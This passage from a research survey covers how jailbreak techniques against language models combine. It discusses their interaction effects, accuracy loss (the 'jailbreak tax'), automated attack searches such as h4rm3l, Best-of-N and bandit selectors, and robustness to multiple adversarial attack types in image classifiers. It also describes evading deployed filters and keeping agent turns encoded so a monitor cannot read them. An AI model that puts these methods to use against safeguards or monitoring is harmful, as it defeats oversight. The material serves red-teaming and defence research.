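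In the three original models, adding the scenario to the bare request raised the share of harmful answers by 5.4 points. Adding it to a request that already included the closing instructions raised the share by 39.4 points, to 65.8%, so the interaction between the two is 34 points.

If every request that succeeds unmodified also succeeds with either transformation added, trying the two transformations separately could succeed on at most 31.8% of requests (the two individual rates, 19.3% and 26.4%, minus the unmodified rate of 13.9%). The combination succeeded on about twice as many. This is much stronger evidence of reinforcement than if the combination had only outperformed the more effective of the two.

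With the persona already in the prompt, the same calculation gives about −3.5 points, so the two parts no longer reinforce each other. Chowdhury and colleagues report the same change of sign after adding a fourth model, Qwen3-14B. This may be partly because there was less room left to improve. Whether two parts reinforce each other can depend on what else is in the prompt, so results for pairs can't fully predict the effect of combining three.

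The judges marked 9,302 of 58,496 answers as uncertain, and 8,001 of these counted as harmful compliance. Chowdhury and colleagues worked out what would happen if the uncertain and borderline labels were wrong in the most damaging way possible. The scenario and the closing instructions would each still help when the other was present, but the interaction between them could be positive or negative. Errors are unlikely to follow that pattern, but the sign of the interaction is less certain than the weaker claim that each part helps when the other is present.

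To see why these two parts would reinforce each other, Chowdhury and colleagues looked for where each takes effect inside Llama-3.1-8B. In a run with the scenario, they replaced the outputs of three attention heads, which combine information from different positions in the text, with the outputs those heads had produced without it. This reduced harmful answers by 56.2 percentage points. For the closing instructions, the most effective single site was a different type of component in an earlier layer, where the same procedure reduced harmful answers by 33.3 points.

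The scenario and the closing instructions seem to act partly in different places. This fits, but doesn't prove, the idea that attacks combine well when they exploit different weaknesses. The researchers also tested whether the effect of one site depends on later sites, but could not distinguish the results from those of control sites.

### What an attack costs the answer

An attack can get a model to answer a request but make the answer worse. This loss of quality is called the jailbreak tax. It is hard to measure on real harmful requests because judging the answers takes expertise (bomb instructions, for example), and because there is usually no version of the model without safety training to compare with.

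Early results differed on whether jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. The StrongREJECT benchmark of 2024 tested jailbreak techniques on ordinary exam questions and found that they lowered the scores. AgentHarm, a benchmark from the same year for models that carry out tasks with tools, found little loss in performance, but it tested only one jailbreak method.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way round the measurement problem. They made models refuse harmless questions that have known answers, then used jailbreaks to get the answers back. In some experiments a system prompt told the model not to answer questions about mathematics or biology. In others they trained the model to refuse them. They define the tax as

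$$\text{JTax} = \frac{\text{BaseUtil} - \text{JailUtil}}{\text{BaseUtil}},$$

where BaseUtil is the original model's accuracy and JailUtil is the accuracy on questions that the jailbroken model did answer. Refusals don't count towards the tax, so an attack can rarely work and still have a low one.

The eight attacks reduced accuracy by very different amounts. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, normally solved 93.9% of the grade-school maths problems. After PAIR, in which a language model keeps rewriting the prompt, it lost up to 91% of that accuracy, so at worst it solved about 8% of the problems it answered. This happened even though Nikolić and colleagues had told the rewriting model to change only the text around the question. Filling the prompt with examples of compliance reduced accuracy only slightly, but it got the model to answer the biology questions less than 20% of the time.

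The loss of accuracy seems to come from the attack rather than the refusal training, because the model still had the knowledge. A different, simple attack, which cancelled the system prompt's instruction, restored the answers with no loss of accuracy. In another example, a different model had to compare what two drug couriers earned after 20 shipments. It gave a detailed explanation but split the shipments wrongly between pay rates and arrived at 7 kilograms instead of 20. A judge that checked only for a compliant, detailed answer would have counted this as a success.

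For a test closer to real safety training, Nikolić and colleagues reworded maths problems to mention bombs or drugs, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused most of them. PAIR and a related method, TAP, got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. This drop was measured against the same problems reworded to mention unicorns and magic potions, so the odd subject matter can't explain it.

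Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between an attack's success rate and its tax, and harder maths problems did not consistently lead to a higher tax. The tax was about as high for the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 as for the versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters, so at the time it seemed reasonable to think that stronger models would not make jailbreaks more useful.

### Stronger models lose less

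Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic came to a different conclusion a year later. They tested their 28 attacks on Claude models from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, using five sets of biology and science questions. Many of the attacks came from outside experts who had tried to break Anthropic's safeguards, and several combine an encoding with a persona or false instructions. For each attack, the researchers tried ten ways of asking for the answer, such as telling the model to decode the text first, and kept the best result. They did the same without an attack to get a fair baseline.

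They measured the loss for attack $j$, benchmark $b$ and model $m$ as

$$\text{RelDeg}(j,b,m) = 1 - \frac{\text{Acc}(j,b,m)}{\text{Acc}_0(b,m)},$$

where $\text{Acc}_0$ is the accuracy without an attack. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at maximum thinking effort, a setting in which the model reasons at length before it answers. The table shows accuracy before and after the attacks on three of the five benchmarks. The average losses for the four rows in between are arithmetic on the published accuracies.

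| Model | GPQA Diamond (hard science) | WMDP Bio (biology knowledge) | CloningScenarios (laboratory planning) | Average relative loss, all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6 → 39.1 | 82.2 → 55.1 | 57.6 → 39.7 | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 70.2 → 51.4 | 85.5 → 73.8 | 63.6 → 44.7 | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2 → 56.6 | 86.4 → 77.8 | 66.7 → 48.4 | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3 → 68.5 | 88.5 → 82.4 | 75.8 → 62.7 | 11.8% |
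| Opus 4.6 | 85.9 → 70.9 | 88.7 → 83.5 | 75.8 → 62.7 | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 92.4 → 87.3 | 89.9 → 87.8 | 97.0 → 73.2 | 7.7% |

In the last three rows, thinking time seems to have made more difference than the change from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Most of the remaining loss comes from CloningScenarios, and without it the figure for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking would be about 3.5%. The CloningScenarios baselines are all multiples of 1/33, so the set probably has only 33 questions, and a few answers could change that result noticeably.

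Much of the difference between models seems to come from how well they decode the question. Zhu and colleagues read answers from three of the models and found that accuracy correlated strongly with successful decoding. Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Inability to decode also protected GPT-3.5 Turbo from Base64 in 2023, but this protection disappears as models improve. Attacks that used role-play or false instructions instead of a cipher reduced Haiku 4.5's accuracy considerably, but from Sonnet 4 onwards the reduction was typically less than 10%.

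Performance fell more on questions that need reasoning than on questions that need recall. Averaged over the models, the loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP Bio. Perhaps reading a disguised prompt uses some of the capacity the model would otherwise use to solve the problem. Zhu and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they call the pattern suggestive because it rests on five benchmarks that also differ in other ways.

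### Longer attacks cost more

The most useful result for stacked attacks is that attacks that added more tokens to the question tended to come with a larger loss of accuracy. Zhu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.69 between the two, where 1 would mean that both put the attacks in the same order. The correlation was 0.85 on GPQA Diamond and 0.41 on CloningScenarios, where the median attack already added almost 16,000 tokens. How unusual the text was, as measured by a model, did not predict the loss.

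Stacking usually makes a prompt longer, so one would expect it to raise the tax, but length is only a rough proxy for the number of techniques. A cipher that replaces each letter with several symbols can add thousands of tokens without adding a second technique. Ciphers don't fully explain the correlation between length and tax, though, because it also held, at 0.72, among the nine attacks that Zhu and colleagues classed as non-cipher. None of these studies measured the tax of a pair and of each of its parts on the same questions, which would be needed to isolate the effect of stacking.

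The loss of answer quality can decide whether a stacked attack is worth using. Suppose a simple attack succeeds on 30% of requests with no loss of quality, while a stacked one succeeds on 40% but with the average loss that Zhu and colleagues measured. On Haiku 4.5, the stacked attack would produce about 27% as many good answers as the undefended model could give, which is worse than the simple attack's 30%. On Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, the figure would be about 37%, so the stacked attack would be better. Complicated prompts confuse weaker models, which gives them some protection that stronger models mostly lack.

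The results from 2025 and 2026 may not conflict. The highest jailbreak taxes that Nikolić and colleagues measured came from PAIR and TAP, which use a language model to rewrite the prompt. Zhu and colleagues tested neither. Their attacks use fixed templates, and a model that can decode the question recovers it intact. A larger model may be much better at reading a cipher but no better at answering a question that a rewrite has buried or distorted. The studies also count refusals differently. Zhu and colleagues divide by all questions, so a refusal counts as a loss of accuracy, which if anything makes their low figures for Opus more striking.

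Zhu and colleagues also report that an automated search produced prompts that evaded Anthropic's deployed filters with very little loss of accuracy. They conclude that developers should not rely on jailbreaks making answers less accurate when they argue that a model is safe. That seems right for question answering, at least for Claude models, the only ones they tested. They used harmless questions and assumed that accuracy losses on harmful ones would be similar.

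Attacks may reduce performance more on longer tasks. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues applied nine of the attacks to a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training. The model had to complete 30 open-ended biology tasks by searching the web and delegating work to copies of itself. Its average performance loss was 40%, compared with 8% to 15% on the question sets. The loss was 1.7% with ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, and 60.7% with Morse code.

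The researchers had to push the model to keep working in cipher. Otherwise, it decoded the task once and continued in plain text, which a monitor could have read. Even then, only 27.5% to 76.5% of its turns stayed encoded, depending on the cipher. An attacker might lose less accuracy by putting more work into adapting the attacks, but might lose more if every turn had to stay encoded.

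## How combinations are searched automatically

Bugnot and colleagues could try every ordered pair of their twelve operators because there were only 132. Larger collections make this impossible. WildTeaming, a tool from 2024 for finding weaknesses in models, draws on about 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 jailbreak tactics from the internet. Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, point out that one request with two tactics gives

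$$50{,}000 \times 13{,}000^2 \approx 8.5\ \text{trillion}$$

possible instructions for writing an attack. This counts the two orders of the tactics separately, but halving the number hardly helps. Their experiments took ten to twelve hours per 10,000 attacks, and at that pace it would take about a million years to try them all.

So the share of possible attacks that a tester has tried will always be close to zero, and coverage needs another definition. Random sampling can estimate how common successful attacks are. A formal language for attacks can define exactly which attacks a search can reach. A selector that learns from its results can look for as many different successful attacks as possible, which the tester can then count.

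### Random sampling

Random sampling works better than the size of the space suggests. In one experiment, Zymet and colleagues created 10,000 attacks by randomly pairing requests with a single tactic each, which covered about one in 67,000 of the possible pairs. Against Mistral-7B, a small open model, 25.2% of the attacks succeeded, with a sampling error of less than one percentage point. However, random sampling is bad at finding rare weaknesses. If one attack in 10,000 exploits a particular weakness, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 random draws will miss it.

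In *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions*, Huang (2024) sampled encodings in this way, building them from 20 reversible transformations such as Morse code, spelling words backwards and replacing letters with digits. Because each transformation is reversible, a program can decode the model's answer. There are 7,220 ordered sequences of two or three different transformations, although some make no sense (for example, converting text to binary before swapping whole words). Each prompt explained the sequence to the model with a harmless worked example.

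Huang first tried the 20 transformations separately. Many had low success rates, but on every model the share of requests broken by at least one transformation was much higher than the share broken by the best single one, so different transformations must have worked on different requests. Huang then drew 25 random compositions for each of 320 requests and counted a request as broken if any composition succeeded. The success rate ranged from 83.8% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 91.2% on Claude 3 Opus, about the same as for the 20 single transformations together. The success rate was low with only one random composition per request.

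This suggests that the gain came from variety, and that a typical composition was no stronger than a typical single transformation. Even weak attacks can produce these results. If each composition had an independent 8% chance of success on every request, 25 of them would break about 88% of requests. Composition gives the tester new variants to try after the original 20 are used up.

The absolute success rates are less certain, because false positives from the judge, GPT-4o-mini, also accumulate over attempts. If a judge wrongly marks 2% of failed attacks as successes, and its errors are independent, it will record a success for about 40% of requests after 25 failed attempts. The same problem affects the 20 single transformations almost as much, so the comparison between the two methods is more reliable than either success rate.

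### Searching a language of attacks

*H4RM3L* (Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) introduces a small programming language for attacks. A program in this language, h4rm3l, applies a series of operators to a request, each with its own settings. Some operators perform a known type of attack, such as Base64 encoding or translation. There are also two generic operators, one that adds any chosen text before or after the request and one that runs any Python code on it. The language can therefore express every possible transformation of a text, so the space of possible attacks is precisely defined but infinite.

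Doumbouya and colleagues searched for combinations by having a language model write new programs. In each round, the model saw 15 example programs and proposed 20 more. The researchers tested each proposal on five harmful requests and added those with above-average success rates to the pool of examples.

They compared three rules for choosing the 15 examples. One chose at random. Another gave each program a random score from a beta distribution, a distribution over numbers between 0 and 1:

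$$\text{score} \sim \text{Beta}\big(\lambda t s,\ \lambda t(1-s)\big).$$

Here $s$ is the program's measured success rate, $t$ is the round number and $\lambda$ is a constant. The average score is always $s$, but the scores vary less as $t$ grows. A weak program therefore has some chance of serving as an example in early rounds but very little in later ones. The remaining rule rewarded a program for the success of the programs the model wrote after seeing it.

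Both rules that used past results did better than random choice. Against GPT-4o, the rule based on a program's own success did best. The average success rate of its top 20 programs passed 80% by the tenth round, after at most 200 proposals and about 1,000 queries to GPT-4o. Reaching the same level against Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama-3-8B took more than 60 rounds.

The search did much worse when Doumbouya and colleagues allowed only the two generic operators. Even after 80 rounds, the average for the top 20 was below 70%. In theory these two operators can express all the others, so the restriction ruled out no attacks. The search apparently needed the named operators as building blocks, which came from people who already knew which kinds of attack tend to work. A search of this type may therefore be poor at finding families of attack that nobody has thought of, although it did find a few ciphers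 that were not in its initial examples.

The success rates recorded during the search are too high because each program was tested on only five requests. A program that works half the time has about a 3% chance of succeeding on all five, so among hundreds of programs several will look perfect by luck. Doumbouya and colleagues therefore retested the ten best programs for each model on 50 requests. The highest rates were 94% on GPT-4o, 90% on Llama-3-70B and 44% on Claude 3 Sonnet. The Claude figure is not comparable with the others because Anthropic had noticed the harmful traffic and applied extra filters to the researchers' account. The judge was also fairly inaccurate, as 28% of the answers it marked as harmful were not harmful according to human labels.

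In the h4rm3l search, programs with more operators generally had higher success rates. This seems to conflict with Bugnot and colleagues' finding that most pairs did no better than the stronger technique alone. But Bugnot and colleagues tested every pair, whereas the h4rm3l search kept building on programs that had already worked. Its later programs may have been longer but succeeded more often for other reasons, such as better settings. Removing one operator at a time from the successful programs would show how much each contributed.

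### A selector that learns from its results

Instead of writing programs, Zymet and colleagues trained a selector to choose among WildTeaming's requests and tactics. It faces a common dilemma in machine learning. If it only repeats what has worked, it may never find other weaknesses, but if it only tries new combinations, it wastes what it has learned. In the main experiments, each trial went as follows:

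1. The selector draws 500 candidates at random, each consisting of a request and a tactic.
2. It converts the request and the tactic into ten numbers each. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so a result for one text also provides information about others like it.
3. A small neural network with 2,201 weights predicts how likely each candidate is to succeed. The selector also calculates how uncertain each prediction is.
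4. It draws a random score for each candidate, centred on the prediction and more widely spread if the prediction is uncertain. It then picks the candidate with the highest score.
5. A language model, Mixtral, writes an attack that applies the chosen tactic to the chosen request. The target model answers it, and a judge marks the result as a success or a failure.
6. The network learns from the result. If the attack succeeded, the selector won't use that exact pair again.

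Step 4 is called Thompson sampling. For candidate $k$, with predicted success $\mu_k$, the score is

$$\hat r_k \sim \mathcal N(\mu_k, \sigma_k^2), \qquad \sigma_k^2 = \lambda\, g_k^\top U^{-1} g_k.$$

The vector $g_k$ describes how the prediction for candidate $k$ would change if the network's weights changed. The matrix $U$ starts at $\lambda$ times the identity matrix and adds $g g^\top$ for each candidate the selector picks. A candidate that resembles many earlier picks therefore has a small $\sigma_k$, so its score stays close to the prediction. The selector can still pick an unfamiliar candidate with a mediocre prediction if its randomly drawn score is high. A larger $\lambda$ makes the selector explore more.

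Zymet and colleagues ran 10,000 trials with each of two versions, one with $\lambda = 1$ and one with $\lambda = 0.1$ or $0.01$, and compared both with WildTeaming's random choice. The table gives the success rate, followed in brackets by the number of different requests that succeeded at least once.

| Target | Random choice | Selector, more exploration | Selector, less exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
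| Mistral-7B | 25.2% (2,408) | 36.3% (3,021) | 56.7% (2,613) |
| Llama-3-70B | 8.8% (864) | 15.5% (1,321) | 45.0% (1,052) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.3% (1,763) | 24.7% (2,240) | 55.8% (1,900) |

On Llama-3-70B, the version with less exploration had about five times the success rate of random choice but broke only 22% more requests. The version with more exploration broke 53% more, despite its much lower success rate. A developer who wants varied examples for safety training should probably prefer the version with more exploration. The other version would suit someone who wants to find the worst weak spots quickly.

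The selector chooses the request as well as the tactic, so it can raise its success rate by moving to requests that the model answers more readily. This seems to have happened against Llama-3-70B, where the version with less exploration concentrated more on medical and health topics. It narrowed its choice of requests much more than its tactics, from which Zymet and colleagues infer that the models' safeguards may depend more on the topic than on the tactic. The 45.0% is therefore not a standard attack success rate, which is measured on a fixed list of requests. A selector might also learn which topics the judge tends to mislabel, since it learns only from the judge's verdicts.

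These results also don't show that stacking works, because each attack used only one tactic. When Zymet and colleagues used three tactics per attack, random choice did no better than before (25.0% on Mistral-7B and 17.7% on Llama-3.3-70B). The selector's success rate fell slightly on Mistral-7B, to 54.1%, and a lot on Llama-3.3-70B, to 37.1%, but it succeeded on more distinct requests (3,663 and 2,725 respectively). The extra tactics seem to have made the attacks more varied but not stronger, much as in Huang's experiment. The comparison for Mistral-7B is not quite clean, because the run with three tactics also used a smaller $\lambda$. It is also unclear how often Mixtral used all three tactics in the attacks it wrote.

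A second experiment fixed the request and let the trained selector choose only the tactic. On the 400 requests of HarmBench, a standard test set, it succeeded on 100% against Mistral-7B and 93.4% against Llama-3-70B, compared with 97.6% and 67.2% for the best rival method. But the selector had up to 150 attempts per request. If the attempts were independent, a 3% chance of success on each would be enough to break 99% of requests. The comparison does not include choosing tactics at random with the same 150 attempts, so it is hard to tell how much the selector contributed.

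### Letting a language model choose

A language model can also pick the combination itself, using general knowledge instead of a trained selector. Xiong, Chen and Ho (2025), in *CoP*, gave a model seven "principles", such as rephrasing the prompt or changing its style. There are only 127 ways to choose one or more principles, but the model decides on the wording, so each choice can produce many different prompts. The model first rewrites the request without the principles. If this fails, it picks some principles and applies them all at once. A judge scores the target's answer from 1 to 10, and the next attempt starts from the best prompt so far. This usually continues for up to ten rounds.

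The method succeeded on 88.75% of the HarmBench requests against GPT-4 Turbo. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet it succeeded on 38%, which Xiong and colleagues describe as a 19-fold improvement on earlier methods. They used 50 requests for that model, so the improvement is from one success to 19.

The most common choice in successful attacks on six models was a single principle, which accounted for 12% of those attacks, while the most common combination accounted for 9.8%. These shares partly reflect which principles the model tended to pick, so they don't show how often each choice worked.

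The query counts raise more doubts about how much composition helps. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, successful attacks took 1.36 queries on average, so at least 64% of them must have succeeded on the first query. In the published algorithm, the first query tests the initial rewrite, before the model has applied any principles. If the average includes that query, most of the successes on Gemini did not involve composition. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took about 16 queries per success, so later rounds clearly mattered there, but the extra attempts could have helped as much as the principles did.

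The results also depend on the judge that guides the search. In a separate test on OpenAI's o1, the success rate was 27.3% when GPT-4 scored the attempts and 69.7% when GPT-4o did. Xiong and colleagues explain that GPT-4 was too strict, so the search threw away prompts that had worked.

*A Multimodal Automatic Redteaming Evaluation based on Atomic Jailbreak Strategy Decoupling* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to models that accept images. It sorted 30 strategies into six groups of five. Three groups apply to text and three to images, covering the structure, apparent meaning and encoding of each type of input. A language model picks one strategy from each group, which allows 15,625 combinations, and is supposed to make sure that the strategies don't conflict. Other models then produce the text and the image. The attack succeeded on 97.7% of 350 requests against the August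 2025 version of GPT-5, with up to ten queries per request.

Zhao and colleagues also added the groups in stages, using 50 requests about illegal activities:

| Strategies (text and image) | Success rate on GPT-5 | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | – |
| Structure | 86% | 4.41 |
| Structure, meaning | 98% | 2.38 |
| Structure, meaning, encoding | 100% | 1.90 |

Most of the increase comes with the first stage, but that stage seems to add retries as well as strategies. The 8% matches the main experiment's result for plain requests, which apparently got one attempt each. At that rate, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 57% of the time, though repeating an identical request would probably succeed less often. The later stages are easier to interpret because they all had the same limit of ten queries. They added six successful requests and then one more, and cut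 the average number of queries by more than half, so composition here mainly reduced the number of attempts needed.

### More attempts or better attempts

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest evidence on how the two effects differ. The attack makes small random changes to a request, such as shuffling letters and changing capitals, and keeps sending new versions until one succeeds. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single unaltered request worked 0.6% of the time. The attack succeeded on 41% of 159 HarmBench requests within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. The researchers read every answer the judge flagged, so false positives should be much less of a problem than in the other studies.

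To separate the effect of variety from that of repetition, Hughes and colleagues also sent each unaltered request 500 times. With the same number of attempts, altered versions succeeded on between 24% and 68% of requests on three models, 3.5 to 22 times as many as repetition alone. Luck still plays a large part, because successful prompts worked only about a third of the time when resubmitted.

The success rate after $N$ attempts roughly followed

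$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants for each model. If every request were equally hard, with a chance $p$ of success per attempt, the left-hand side would eventually shrink like $(1-p)^N$, which is much faster. The slower decline suggests that requests differ widely in difficulty. Hughes and colleagues could predict the rate after 10,000 attempts from the first 1,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, so a tester with a small budget can at least estimate what a larger one would achieve.

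They then combined these random changes with a second attack, which for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a many-examples prefix of 100 invented exchanges. The prefix alone succeeded on 6.3% of requests. With the random changes added, it reached a 74% success rate after 274 attempts instead of about 6,000. That is a 22-fold reduction, although the paper reports it as 28-fold and elsewhere gives 34-fold for text attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. With the full number of attempts, the combination raised the final success rate by 20 percentage points on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 12 on GPT-4o. Extra attempts can't explain these gains, since both versions of the attack had the same attempt limit.

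The combined attack needs fewer queries, but it isn't necessarily cheaper to run. A hundred exchanges contain far more text than a one-sentence request, so 274 long prompts may well contain more text in total than 6,000 short ones. The combined attack also shuffled the order of the exchanges, which added variety. For GPT-4o and the Gemini models, the researchers first had to find a prefix. They let a language model revise it up to 30 times and tested each version on four requests, which took up to 120 queries before the attack itself began.

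Whether computing time or the number of queries matters more depends on the attacker. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer has to pay for computing time but can make as many attempts as they like. On a commercial service, every failed attempt gives the provider a chance to notice, as Doumbouya and colleagues found when Anthropic put extra filters on their account. An attack that needs 274 queries instead of 6,000 gives the provider far fewer chances, even if each query takes more computing time.

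## What image classifiers showed about robustness to several kinds of attack

Once testers have found attacks that work, developers can train a model on them. Years before ChatGPT appeared, researchers studying image classifiers asked whether such training also protects against other kinds of attack. Images are an easier case than text because researchers can measure how far an attacked image is from the original.

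An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly to make a model misclassify it. A photo of a cat may still look like a cat to a person, while the classifier labels it a truck. The type of attack depends on what the attacker may change:

| Type | What the attacker does | What is limited |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | Changes every pixel a little | The largest change to any one pixel |
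| $\ell_1$ | Typically changes a few pixels a lot | The sum of all the changes |
| $\ell_2$ | Something in between | The square root of the sum of the squared changes |
| Rotation and shift | Turns or moves the whole image | The angle and the distance |
| Elastic deformation | Stretches the image as if it were printed on rubber | How far the image may stretch at any point |

### Training against one type or several

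The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images with their correct labels. Let $x$ be an image, $y$ its label, $r$ a change from the allowed set $S$, and $L$ a loss that is high when the classifier $f_\theta$ is wrong. Training against one type looks for the weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{r \in S} L\big(f_\theta(x+r),\, y\big)\Big].$$

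The inner maximum is the most damaging change to each image. Finding it exactly is too hard, so developers approximate it with an attack that follows the model's gradients for several steps.

With $n$ types of change, $S_1$ to $S_n$, there are two obvious extensions. A developer can train on the average over the types,

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{r \in S_i} L\big(f_\theta(x+r),\, y\big)\Big],$$

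or on whichever type does the most damage to each image,

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{i}\,\max_{r \in S_i} L\big(f_\theta(x+r),\, y\big)\Big].$$

The worst-case version is appropriate when the attacker can choose the type of attack. Its natural measure is union accuracy, the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every type of attack. Union accuracy is the defender's counterpart to the union success rate.

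### A proof that robustness can conflict

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, introduced both extensions and proved that robustness to one type can rule out robustness to another. Their proof uses an artificial classification task. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and each input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

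$$x_0 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p_0 \\ -y & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad x_1,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\,1).$$

A single weak feature is almost useless because its average $\eta$ is tiny compared with its random variation, but the sum of many weak features is reliable. With 10,000 weak features and $\eta = 0.02$, the sum averages 200 or −200, depending on the label, and has a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is correct 97.7% of the time. Suppose the strong feature is also correct 97.7% of the time.

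The $\ell_\infty$ attacker can change each feature by up to $2\eta$, or 0.04. This is enough to move the average of every weak feature from 0.02 to −0.02, which makes the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. The $\ell_1$ attacker can change the features by a total of up to 2, and uses all of it to reverse the strong feature.

Now compare an input labelled $+1$ after the $\ell_\infty$ attack with an input labelled $-1$ after the $\ell_1$ attack. In both, the strong feature points to $+1$ and the weak features point to $-1$, with the same probabilities. No classifier can tell these inputs apart, and any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. Let $q$ be the probability that the classifier answers $+1$ to such inputs, and $s$ the probability that it answers $+1$ when the features point the opposite way. Its accuracies under the two attacks are

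$$\text{Acc}_\infty = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + q - s), \qquad \text{Acc}_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + s - q),$$

which always add up to 1. The average is therefore 50%, the same as for a classifier that ignores the input and always answers $+1$. A cleverer attacker might push it lower still.

In the numerical example, the accuracies are:

| What the classifier uses | No attack | $\ell_\infty$ attack | $\ell_1$ attack |
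|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature | 97.7% | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| Both, weighted for the best accuracy without an attack | 99.5% | 14.1% | 85.9% |

Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for $\ell_\infty$ changes combined with rotations and shifts. In one of their examples, which allows shifts of up to three pixels, a separate classifier for each type of change can keep its error below 10%, but any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5% across both types.

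The proof assumes that the attacks are strong enough to reverse the features, and that each useful feature can be reversed by one attack or the other. Real images may contain features that neither attack can reverse, and Tramèr and Boneh describe their task as much simpler than real data. The theorem therefore shows that a conflict is possible, but experiments are needed to measure its size on real images.

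### The conflict on real images

They tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that even simple classifiers label almost perfectly. The table shows the accuracy of models trained in different ways:

| Trained against | $\ell_\infty$ attacks | $\ell_1$ attacks | $\ell_2$ attacks | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| $\ell_1$ | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
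| $\ell_2$ | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| Average of all three | 76.7% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 49.9% |
| Worst of all three | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

Training on all three types helped a lot, but the model still misclassified about half of the digits. Without a conflict between the types, one model could in principle have matched the best result in each column, for a union accuracy of up to 71.8%.

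Part of the shortfall came from a flaw in the training. The model trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks had learned to ignore pixel values below 0.3, the largest change those attacks could make. An $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ attack can push a pixel past this threshold, but until it does, the gradient is zero and doesn't show which pixel to change. A gradient-based $\ell_2$ attack left the model with 78.1% accuracy, while one that works without gradients cut it to 14.0%. The models trained on all three types of attack also learned to ignore small pixel values. This disabled the attacks used to train them, so the models seemed more robust during training than they were.

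On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos in ten classes, the conflict was much milder. Separate models reached 71.0% accuracy against $\ell_\infty$ attacks and 66.2% against $\ell_1$ attacks. The best joint model had a union accuracy of 61.1%, about five points below the ideal of 66.2%. It classified 62.5% of images correctly under $\ell_1$ attacks alone, so letting the attacker also try $\ell_\infty$ changes lowered its accuracy by only 1.4 points, and most images that survived one type of attack survived both.

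Protection also transferred better from $\ell_1$ to $\ell_\infty$ attacks than the other way around. Training against $\ell_1$ attacks alone gave 53.4% accuracy against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, but training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks alone gave only 16.4% against $\ell_1$ attacks.

### Attacks that mix two types

Union accuracy assumes that the attacker picks one type of attack per image. Tramèr and Boneh also considered an attacker who mixes two types, using a fraction $\beta$ of the limit for one and $1-\beta$ of the limit for the other. For example, the attacker could rotate an image by half the permitted angle and then change each pixel by half the permitted amount.

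In the artificial task, mixing the two types of attack can defeat a classifier that resists each type separately. With slightly different limits from those in the proof, one classifier has an error of at most 35% against an attacker who picks one of the two types. An attacker who mixes them uses a third of the $\ell_1$ limit to set the strong feature to zero and two thirds of the $\ell_\infty$ limit to move the average of the weak features to zero. The input then contains no information about the label, so every classifier is wrong half the time.

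Experiments on the models trained on the worst of two types gave a mixed picture:

| Data | Types | Accuracy, attacker picks one type | Accuracy, attacker mixes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | $\ell_\infty$, rotation and shift | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, rotation and shift | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_1$ | 61.1% | 58.0% |

Tramèr and Boneh regard the last drop, three points on 1,000 images, as no real gain for the attacker. They also found that mixing $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ changes gains nothing against a linear classifier. The two results are consistent because neural networks behave almost linearly for small changes. Rotation works differently from adding noise, and combining the two was clearly stronger than choosing between them.

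### Why the strength of an attack matters

Each of these results depends on the chosen limits. An $\ell_1$ limit of 10 and an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.3 are in different units, so a model may seem to lack robustness to one type only because the tester made that attack stronger. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) therefore used five types of attack, including elastic deformation and changes to the compressed form of a JPEG image, at six or seven strengths each, for a total of 32 attacks. They trained models against each type at a range of strengths on 100 classes from ImageNet, a large photo collection, and tested every model against every attack.

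The researchers' weakest attacks were so mild that training against them hardly affected accuracy on normal images. The strongest greatly reduced accuracy even after training, or changed the image so much that it could confuse people. When the researchers deliberately chose a narrower, uneven range of strengths, $\ell_1$ and elastic attacks looked stronger than in the full results.

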